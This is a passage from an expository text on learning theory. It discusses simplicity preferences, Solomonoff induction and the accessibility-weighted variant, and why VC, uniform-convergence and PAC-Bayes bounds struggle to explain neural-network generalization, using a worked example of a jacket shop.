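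Conversely, any set of weights adding up to at most 1 defines a language in which a rule of weight w has a description of about log₂(1/w) bits. A shop that strongly favours one coin-toss rule can therefore accurately say that it prefers simple rules, if it measures simplicity in a language that describes that rule in one bit.

### Sterkenburg's argument for simple classes

Sterkenburg accepts these objections and defends a preference for simple classes, not simple rules. The argument has two premises:

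1. To have the guarantees that ERM comes close to the best rule in the class and that training error is close to true risk, one must keep the capacity of the class low.
2. One should aim to have these guarantees.
3. So one should keep the class simple.

The fundamental theorem implies that the guarantees require low capacity. This argument identifies what is needed to reach a goal, so it doesn't assume that the true rule is simple.

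The premise that one should aim for the guarantees is weaker. A shop that pursued them above all else would end up with a class containing only one rule, such as "always no". That class has VC dimension 0, so the guarantee would be as strong as possible, but the shop would learn nothing because it would have no other rule to choose.

Sterkenburg identifies this premise as the argument's weak point and limits it. People start a learning problem with some beliefs about it, and the class has to express those beliefs. A shop that knows only that the jacket fits some range of builds can't reasonably adopt a class with one rule, because it doesn't know which rule to choose, so its class has to include many. The advice is therefore to keep the class as simple as one's knowledge allows, which means using a less simple class when one knows less.

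In the shop's illustrative figures for 200 customers, upright rectangles have one point less estimation error than tilted ones but seven points more approximation error. The argument for simplicity accounts only for the one-point gain. An owner who knows that taller people of the same build weigh more has good reason to expect upright rectangles to lose more in approximation error than they gain in estimation error, and that knowledge should decide the choice. Where the shop has no such reason, or where two classes express its beliefs equally well, the argument favours the class with the lower capacity. It gives no reason to prefer rectangles to the same rectangles with every answer reversed, because the two classes have the same capacity.

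Engineers have followed this kind of advice. Sterkenburg cites a 1989 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits. They aimed to use as few free parameters as they could without losing too much of the network's computational power, and they cited its lower VC dimension as a reason to expect good results. Deciding how much power the network could lose required a judgment about handwriting.

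The argument has little force when people know too little to justify any small class. Sterkenburg accepts that this would be a serious restriction if such cases were typical. The proposed remedy is SRM, which uses training error to help limit the preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg also accepts that the argument will not satisfy anybody who wants a justification from the ground up. Like the work of Charles Peirce and Bas van Fraassen, it belongs to a tradition of asking how to improve the beliefs we already have rather than what ultimately supports them.

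### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

The philosopher John Norton holds that only facts about the subject matter can support an inference. On this view, when a preference for simplicity works, "simplicity" stands for facts that nobody has spelled out. Sterkenburg lists the facts that Norton identifies for fitting a curve to data. The errors must behave as the method assumes, the formulas must match the processes that produced the data, and the curves the method tries early must correspond to the stronger or more probable processes.

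The point about formulas also applies to the shop's rectangles. On a chart of height against weight, the region where the jacket fits slopes, so upright rectangles do badly. If the assistant instead plots height against weight minus 0.9 times height, and 0.9 is about the right slope, the region becomes roughly an upright rectangle. Someone who recommends upright rectangles because they are simple is therefore recommending different rules on the two charts. The advice is good on the second chart because bodies get heavier with height at about the rate the assistant chose.

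Sterkenburg replies, following Peter Grünwald, that a learning method is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Starting with simple classes when data are scarce can be clever even if the truth is complicated. In the shop's figures for 200 customers, for instance, upright rectangles do far better than the class of every possible rule, although no rectangle is the best possible rule. The shop can sensibly restrict itself to rectangles without believing that the best rule is one of them.

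The reply justifies using *some* small class, but Norton's claim still holds for the choice of which one. An equally small class of coin-toss rules would do no better than guessing. For cases where the chosen classes match the truth poorly, Sterkenburg relies on the luckiness argument for SRM.

### Weighting every program by its length

The most ambitious attempt to let simplicity decide is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every possible computer program instead of using a hypothesis class, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) as a "gold standard" for reasoning from past to future.

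In this setting, unlike the one the shop has used so far, outcomes arrive one at a time as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and before each one the learner states a probability for each result. Its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. A learner that always says 50% loses one bit per customer. The customers need not be independent draws from one distribution, and an opponent may even choose the sequence.

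Suppose the learner has a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, …, with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most 1. Write ν(x) for the probability that a predictor gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive results. The learner predicts with the weighted mixture

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

The mixture's total loss on x is log₂(1/ξ(x)). Since ξ(x) is at least w_i ν_i(x) for every i, this exceeds the total loss of ν_i by at most log₂(1/w_i) bits, however long the sequence is. With 1,000 equally weighted predictors, the excess is less than 10 bits. Over 10,000 customers, the mixture's average loss is therefore at most 0.001 bits per customer more than that of the best predictor on the list.

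Solomonoff's list contains every program, and a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). The resulting mixture gives x the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, prints a sequence beginning with x when it receives coin tosses as its program. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. If a 500-bit program predicts the shop's customers well, the mixture loses at most 500 bits more than that program does over the shop's whole history. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff Induction* that if any computable probability distribution generates the sequence, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

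This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because most sequences have no computable pattern for the mixture to learn. The mixture's defenders have to assume either that the world is computable or that a learner need only match what some computable method could do.

### Which computer, and how to run it

A program's length depends on the computer it is written for. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so switching computers changes each length by at most the length of the interpreter. Over a long enough sequence, the average extra loss per customer shrinks toward zero, and advocates take the fixed limit as a sign that the choice of computer hardly matters. But an interpreter might take 10,000 bits, while predicting 50% for every customer loses only 200 bits on 200 customers, so the bound is useless at that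 scale.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a result of Jan Leike and Hutter that, with a badly chosen universal computer, Solomonoff's weights can be distributed arbitrarily over the sequences of any given finite length. So for 200 customers, almost any prediction will have some universal computer that supports it. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leike and Hutter also gave examples of how any course of action in any environment can come out as optimal on a suitable computer.

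Averaging over all universal computers does not avoid the choice between them, because one must still decide how much each computer counts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that averaging produces the same family of weightings as choosing one computer.

Sterkenburg also doubts that shortness explains why Solomonoff's method is reliable. The method is reliable because every computable predictor has some positive weight. A theorem shows that any computable system of weights that omits none of the predictors in Solomonoff's list corresponds to some universal computer. So one can give a particular million-bit program half the total weight and still have a Solomonoff mixture. This parallels Pearl's observation about short descriptions, except that what matters here is that no predictor is left out, rather than that the descriptions are few.

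The other difficulty is that no computer can calculate the mixture's predictions. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the result to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every result. But the sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly. Therefore no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed number of bits of every program's, the way Solomonoff's mixture does.

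A computer can produce estimates that converge to the mixture's next prediction, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is. A shop has to predict before the next customer arrives, so it must stop at some estimate. Any computable rule for stopping makes the whole method computable, and Putnam's argument then applies to it.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth argues that the standard answers to these two difficulties conflict. Defenders answer the dependence on a choice of computer by pointing out that different choices agree in the long run, and they answer incomputability by recommending approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original, so two people who approximate different mixtures may never agree.

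### Weighting by accessibility

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Aram Ebtekar, Hutter and Danica Sutherland, 2026) proposes favouring predictors that are *accessible* to the learner, given the information it already has, instead of searching for an absolute measure of simplicity. The paper credits the underlying idea to Gerhard Schurz, who argued that a learner need only compete with methods it could use.

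They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest set of directions to something. The text of *Hamlet* takes well over 100,000 characters to write out, and somewhat fewer in compressed form, but a computer with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only three words. The learner's "information vantage point" is everything it has available, represented by a string q that the universal computer can consult at any time.

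Let M^q(x) be the probability that the computer, with access to q and running a program chosen by coin tosses, prints a sequence beginning with x. This is Solomonoff's mixture with q added. A shop's q might include its sales records, tailoring manuals and the contents of the web. A long program that somebody has already published can then be described by a short command to fetch it. The choice of computer also matters less, because a better one can be stored in q.

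The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor, μ_p, whose program is p. It states that for every sequence x,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c$$

Here L is the total loss, M^{p,q} is the same mixture with access to both p and q, and c depends only on the universal computer. The logarithm is the number of bits of loss the learner would save on x if it were given the rival's program. The proof is short. A learner that has p can run it, so it does about as well as the rival, and adding q increases its loss by at most a constant. Any remaining advantage must come from having p.

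Suppose M^q loses 9,000 bits on the next 10,000 customers, and would lose 7,000 if it could also read a competitor's private fitting notes. A program that contains those notes can then beat it by at most 2,000 bits, plus c. A program that contains next year's results could beat it by far more, but nobody can write that program today. The paper supports this step by proving that a short program, even a randomized one, cannot on average generate a predictor with much more information about x than q already provides. It also notes that adding material to q does not always help. For example, a library of all possible books is useless because directions to a particular book are as long as the book.

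The new bound improves on Solomonoff's in one respect, because it does not count random digits in the rival's program that carry no information about the customers. Solomonoff's bound grows with the program's length, so padding the program with a million such digits might appear to give it a million bits' advantage.

The method needs little prior knowledge to choose between small classes. Suppose the shop does not know whether tall or short people need long sleeves. Right-facing and left-facing thresholds have programs of almost the same length, so the mixture gives them similar weights, and the shop loses only about a bit by learning the direction from its customers. If q contains a tailoring manual, the mixture can favour the right-facing class from the start.

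The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise, but it assumes that the learner has unlimited time and memory and that its losses are logarithmic. The paper remarks that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and it leaves the trade-off between computing time and data to other work. Like the guarantee for ERM, the theorem is comparative. It guarantees that no rival the learner could realistically obtain will do much better than M^q, but not that M^q will predict well. If q contains nothing relevant to jackets, M^q and its rivals may all predict badly.

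Simon McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg are listed among those who dispute the case for universal induction. Sterkenburg's chapter, dated March 2026, predates the accessibility proposal and addresses the general approach. Some of its objections lose force because the proposal answers, at least in outline, the question of which computer to use. The learner should use the one that fits what it already knows.

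The objection about approximation still stands, because every method that anyone can run is computable and so lacks the property that makes Solomonoff's ideal attractive. Sterkenburg adds that, for any computable method, some choice of universal computer and time limit makes it count as an approximation to that ideal. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable method until somebody says which approximations are better on realistic amounts of data. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for preferring some approximations will look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

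Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept part of this. They write that a learner with limited resources cannot commit to a universal weighting at the start and has to build up its bias as it goes. Such a learner has to decide which programs to try first, but their theorem assumes there is time to try them all and doesn't specify an order.

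## Neural networks whose capacity gives no useful bound

Today's image recognition and language software uses neural networks. The guarantees for ERM hold for these networks but give no useful numerical bound. A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The arrangement of the units, or architecture, determines the hypothesis class, which contains one hypothesis for every setting of the weights. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error on a few examples at a time.

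### An error term of 14

A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sketches a proof of an upper bound for networks whose units have only two possible outputs. Each unit then works like a half-plane in more dimensions, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma a unit with w weights can produce at most (em)^w labellings of m inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the count for the whole network is at most the product of the counts for its units, which is (em)^p for a network with p weights. A network that shatters m inputs produces 2^m labellings, and 2^m exceeds (em)^p once m is well above p log p. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order p log p. For 1.65 million weights, 2^m ≤ (em)^p holds for m up to about 44 million, so the upper bound on the VC dimension is about 44 million.

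Most modern networks use other kinds of unit, and their exact capacity is hard to work out, so take 10 million as a round figure. Let the sample be the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Without its constant, the error term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000}}=\sqrt{200}\approx 14$$

True risk is never above 1, so any learner, even one that guesses, is guaranteed to have a risk within 14 of the best rule's. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the 14 to 0.1 would take a billion training images.

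### Fitting random labels

This calculation counts every hypothesis the architecture can express. If SGD reached only a small part of them, the capacity that matters would be much lower. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by giving every training image a random label. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a class of low capacity could not fit them. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, once with real labels and once with random ones. The accuracies are in per cent.

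| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1 | 99.8 |
| Three plain layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4 | 100.0 |
| One plain layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5 | 99.3 |

With the real labels, all four networks labelled every training image correctly. With random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. SGD fitted the random labels with the same settings and took only a small multiple of the usual time. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

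The small Inception network had a gap of 14 points between training and test accuracy with real labels, and 90 points with random ones. The architecture, number of images and training procedure were the same. Any bound that depends only on these has to allow for the gap of 90 points, so it can't account for the gap of 14. Rademacher complexity doesn't help either, because it measures how closely a class can match random labels, and the network matched them almost perfectly.

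Engineers also use regularizers, which work somewhat like the penalty in SRM. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights. Turning off weight decay and random image cropping lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, turning off all the regularizers lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the network still classified 60% of new photographs correctly. Regularizers help, but they can't be the main reason these networks generalize.

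Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses a direction along which the inputs all have different positions, and n units that each start to respond just before a different input. The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates only the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one at a time, each correcting the answer for the next input. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough, less than a tenth of the number in any of the four networks.

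### When a perfect fit does no harm

A rule can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict as well as possible, although a perfect fit used to be a standard warning sign. In Town B, a random quarter of the labels are reversed, and the best rule, "x ≥ 0.25", is wrong 25% of the time. We can patch this rule so that it gives each customer in the sample the recorded label and leaves all other predictions unchanged. Because heights are exact, each patch covers a single point that no new customer will hit. The patched rule has a training error of zero and a true risk of 25%, which is the Bayes risk. A rule that memorizes the sample and predicts "no" for everyone else makes the same predictions on the sample, so its training error is also zero, but it is wrong 62.5% of the time on new customers.

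Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation. They point out that on noisy data, a rule with no training errors has a gap between training error and true risk at least as large as the Bayes risk, however large the sample. In Town B the gap is 25 points even for the patched rule, which no rule can beat, so training error is no longer guaranteed to be close to true risk.

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again as it grows further. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the rise in networks of different widths. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, meaning the numbers that reach its last layer. The nearest-neighbour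 error fell steadily as the networks became wider. Only the disagreement between the last layer's predictions and the nearest-neighbour predictions rose and fell, so the rise in test error comes from the last layer.

In another experiment, networks were trained to read digits with an added penalty that pushes images of the same digit apart in the representation. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the level of random guessing. The same architecture can therefore fit the same images almost perfectly and generalize well or hardly at all, depending on which solution SGD finds.

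### Uniform convergence over the rules that training returns

SGD can find rules that fit random labels, but it doesn't return those rules when it trains on real photographs, so a bound could leave them out. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, that uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when we apply it only to the rules that training returns for the distribution at hand.

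Their simplest example uses a linear rule, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sign of the total. Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few measurements carry a weak signal that depends on the label. The other D measurements are noise from a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 32/D. The weights start at zero, and training adds an example's measurements to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracts them if it is −1.

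Take 1,000 examples and a million noise measurements. Multiply each total by the true label, so that a positive score means a correct prediction. With the signal strength in the theorem, the scores are:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0, typically within 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

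The noise adds 32 to the score of a training example because the weights contain that example's noise. A new example's noise is almost uncorrelated with the weights, so the rule mislabels only about four new examples in 100,000. But if we reverse the sign of every noise measurement in the training sample, the same rule mislabels all 1,000 examples.

The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a share δ of the possible samples, but these must be the same samples for every rule. Failing on one member of every pair would mean failing on at least half of all samples, so if δ is at most 1/4, the bound must hold for some sample and its reversal. The rule learned from that sample has a true risk near zero but misclassifies every example in the reversal, so the bound must be almost 1, even though training returns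 only rules that are nearly always right.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network trained in the ordinary way. It had 100,000 hidden units and learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which again gives an equally likely sample. The network mislabelled every moved point.

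Published bounds can also grow with the number of training examples, m, even as test error falls. For a five-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while two published bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Those bounds depend on how far training moves the weights, and the weights moved farther on larger samples. The bounds' dependence on m improved when SGD used more examples at each step.

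None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class on every distribution and still not explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which require that no rule look much better or much worse on a sample than it is. In the example, the learned rule looks far worse on the reversed sample than it is, which is harmless. A one-sided bound would only have to prevent rules from looking better than they are, which is trivial here because every rule that training returns has a true risk near zero. But we know this only from analysing the distribution directly, so such a bound doesn't help prove that the rules are good. They also say that existing techniques are hard to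 make truly one-sided.

Another approach is to prove a bound over only the hypotheses that training visits on the particular sample. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes several bounds of this type. The visited set depends on the data, so most of the bounds contain a term for the strength of that dependence, just as the shop's bound must account for choosing its class after seeing the records. According to the survey, nobody can calculate this term for the training methods in common use, and recent work replaces it with assumptions about how little the visited set changes when a few examples change.

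### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use a weighting of hypotheses instead of a class. The learner fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over hypotheses, before seeing the data. After seeing the data it chooses a posterior Q, which can be any other distribution over hypotheses, and it makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from Q. Write L_D(Q) and L_S(Q) for the average true risk and training error of such rules. A special case of the version that Zhao gives is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

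$$L_D(Q)\;\le\;2L_S(Q)+\frac{2\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{m}$$

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. It measures how far the learner's distribution Q has moved from its prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one rule with prior weight w, the divergence is ln(1/w). For a rule described in ℓ bits and given prior weight 2^(−ℓ), this is ℓ ln 2.

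Suppose a network has a training error of 1% on 50,000 images and δ is 0.05. If the network can be described in 10,000 bits, the bound on its true risk is about 0.3. If the description lists all 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network at 32 bits each, the bound is about 1,460. The number of weights affects the bound only through the length of the description, so a useful bound requires a much shorter description.

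One common way to reduce the divergence is to add random noise to the weights. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread over all of them and lie closer to P. Another is to compress the network by removing weights or storing them less precisely. The bound then applies to the noisy or compressed network rather than the original.

The learner must choose the prior P before seeing the data, for the same reason that it must choose a hypothesis class beforehand. If it could choose P afterwards, it could set P equal to Q. The divergence would then be zero, and the bound would imply that the memorizing rule has a true risk of almost zero.

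### How tight the bounds are

Göring and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 17% for a noisy network on MNIST. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tightened this type of bound in 2021, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2022. Mathieu Bazinet and colleagues (2026) bounded a network's error through a second model trained to stand in for it. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The errors are in per cent.

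| Images | Work | Test error | Bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | 2.5 | 17 | Noisy network |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.3 | Noisy network |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.6 | Trained network |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | not listed | 58.2 | Compressed network |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8 | 17.4 | Trained network |
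| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3 | 12.4 | Trained network |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | not listed | 94.6 | Compressed network |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | 19.4 | 44.6 | Trained network |

Göring and colleagues bound a network's error without using a prior. They divide the training images into five parts and train a network on four of them. They use the fifth to measure the error of the nearest-neighbour method in the representation and how often that method disagrees with the network. They then train a final network on all the training images and use the standard test images, without their labels, to measure how often the two networks disagree. The sum of these three figures, with an allowance for chance in each, bounds the final network's error.

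This is close to using a validation set, and a test set gives a tighter bound with much less work. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If nobody used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the network with a test error of 4.3% has a true risk below 5.7%. Theorists want the other bounds because a low test error doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used compression to bound the error of a small language model at predicting the next word. The bounds were below the error from guessing but far above the model's actual error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* lists this work among some positive signs that such bounds apply to practical networks, but describes the question as still unclear.

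### Why the prior has to suit the data

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for every prior, but it is tight only if the prior gives enough weight to rules that fit the data. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images. Each rule produces exactly one of them, so on average a labelling gets only 10^(−50,000) of the prior's weight. For a typical random labelling, a learner that fits every image therefore has a divergence of about 115,000, and the bound comes to about 4.6. Any prior can give tight bounds for only a tiny share of labellings, and whoever chooses the prior has to choose which ones.

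The reversal argument applies here too. If a prior gives a tight bound on real photographs, we can make a new prior by swapping "cat" and "dog" in every rule's predictions on some set of images. The new prior is just as legitimate. It gives an equally tight bound if the true labels are swapped on the same images, but its bound for the real labels may be vacuous. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that compression bounds are tight only when networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. They note that Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets to meet this condition.

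Knowledge from other data can have the same effect as a good prior. Göring and colleagues also tested representations that other researchers had trained on separate images. With the best of these, the nearest-neighbour method had an error of 0.9% and a bound of 1.4% on CIFAR-10, and an error of 20.9% and a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet. A network with 11.7 million weights had a bound of 20.1% on CIFAR-10 if it had been trained on other photographs and 65.8% if its weights were random, although the class and the number of weights were the same.

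Theorists have proposed many other quantities that might predict which networks generalize, such as the size of the weights or the margin by which a network gets its training examples right. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that no bound calculated from the training sample and the learned rule alone can be tight for all learners and all distributions when the class is large compared with the sample.

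The shop's 40 million combinations of height and weight show why. Suppose a coin toss has fixed the label of each combination, and a learner always returns the same rule, which happens to be exactly right. Its true risk is zero. In a second shop, the labels are also fixed by coin tosses, but the learner copies the 200 labels it has seen and tosses its own coins for the rest. Its true risk is about 50%. In both shops, the rule is a set of coin tosses that matches the labels of the 200 customers in the sample. A formula that uses only the sample and the rule therefore has the same distribution of values in both, so its estimate of the true risk is wrong on average by about 25 percentage points or more in at least one of them.

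The formula might also take the learner into account. This helps with a learner that ignores the data and always returns the same rule, because its training error is close to its true risk. But Gastpar and colleagues showed that if a learner does well on certain distributions, no such bound can be tight for it on every distribution, because samples from distributions it does well on can look just like samples from distributions it fails on. A bound can still be tight on a narrower set of distributions, but choosing that set again requires an assumption about the data.

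*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures rose and fell with the gap between training and test error when one feature of the training changed. Most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap.

### The dispute over simplicity

If capacity doesn't explain why a perfect fit generalizes, some preference among the perfect fits must explain it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that this preference is neither mysterious nor special to neural networks. A learner can use a very flexible class with a soft preference for simpler rules that fit the data, without excluding the complex ones. Wilson thinks that PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for countable classes, which work like SRM with one rule in each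 class, already describe this behaviour. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced the main findings of Zhang and colleagues using Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that can also fit random labels but favours smooth functions.

Linear methods show where such a preference can come from. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the sample exactly. If SGD starts from zero, it finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly in this way, without any regularizer, and got a test error of 1.2%. But a small norm doesn't reliably mean a low error. When they first processed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell to 0.6%.

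Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experiments on neural networks' bias toward simple functions, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used the 2^128 functions that give a yes or no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They set the weights of a small network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Functions whose 128 answers could be compressed into a short description appeared far more often than the rest.

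With one type of unit, they could weaken this bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until the networks made no mistakes on them, and tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the sample did no better than guessing on any target.

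Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions together still outweighed the simple ones. In the strongly biased network, the bias toward simple functions roughly cancelled this growth. These experiments are good evidence that some networks have a strong bias toward simple functions and that this bias causes good generalization on simple targets. They don't show that the targets people care about are simple. Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of networks to the bias combined with structure in the data.

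Researchers find that training favours rules with a low norm, a smooth shape or a short description, and call this a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often then treat it as an application of Occam's razor, as if the name showed that the preference leads to low risk. The fundamental theorem supports a preference for simple classes, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule. Such simplicity also depends on the language of description. In the seven-bit experiments, for example, reordering the 128 strings would change which functions count as simple.

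They consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too strong to explain much. Another is to suppose that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a learner to find. The most promising is probably to look at one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that networks succeed on photographs because they are good at exploiting the particular statistical regularities that photographs have. Damien Teney and colleagues found that networks with standard units are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables, so the same preference helps with images but not with tables.

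Wilson would have to reply that a theorem does exist, since PAC-Bayes gives individual rules bounds that depend on their prior weights. This is partly right. The shop can calculate a PAC-Bayes bound from its own training data, and if it fixed the prior before seeing the data and the bound is low, it has good evidence that the network will generalize, whatever the reason. But the theorem holds equally for priors that favour complicated rules. Although the low bound is evidence that the prior suited the data, the theorem doesn't explain why it did, so the objection stands on that point.

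### How engineers choose an architecture

Engineers don't use capacity bounds to choose an architecture. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following a standard deep learning textbook, note that the bounds are too loose for this and at most give a general reason to keep models simple. Common practice has instead moved towards networks large enough to fit the training data easily.

The choice of network greatly affects accuracy on new images. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the small Inception network and the network with three plain layers had similar numbers of weights and fitted the real training labels perfectly, but the Inception network classified about 86% of new images correctly and the plain network about 52%. The Inception network is convolutional, which means it applies the same weights to every part of an image. This suits photographs, because a cat in the corner looks much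 like a cat in the middle.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that the advantage of one architecture over another depends heavily on the data and the task. It adds that one could, in principle, compare architectures by the probability each gives to the observed labels before training. In practice, engineers choose several candidates based on experience with similar problems, train them, and compare them on a validation set. This would cost too much for the largest models, so engineers train small versions and predict how larger ones will perform using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier results.

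Some of that experience favours building in less. Before convolutional networks, image recognition programs relied on features people had designed by hand, and networks with only convolution and a few similar assumptions did much better. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, convolutional networks have since largely given way to architectures with even weaker built-in structure. These need more data to compensate. Vision transformers are one example. When Göring and colleagues trained a small one on CIFAR-100 alone, its test error was 37%, against 19% for a convolutional network. A larger one, already trained on other photographs, reached a test error of 28% with no further training and only a nearest-neighbour rule on top.
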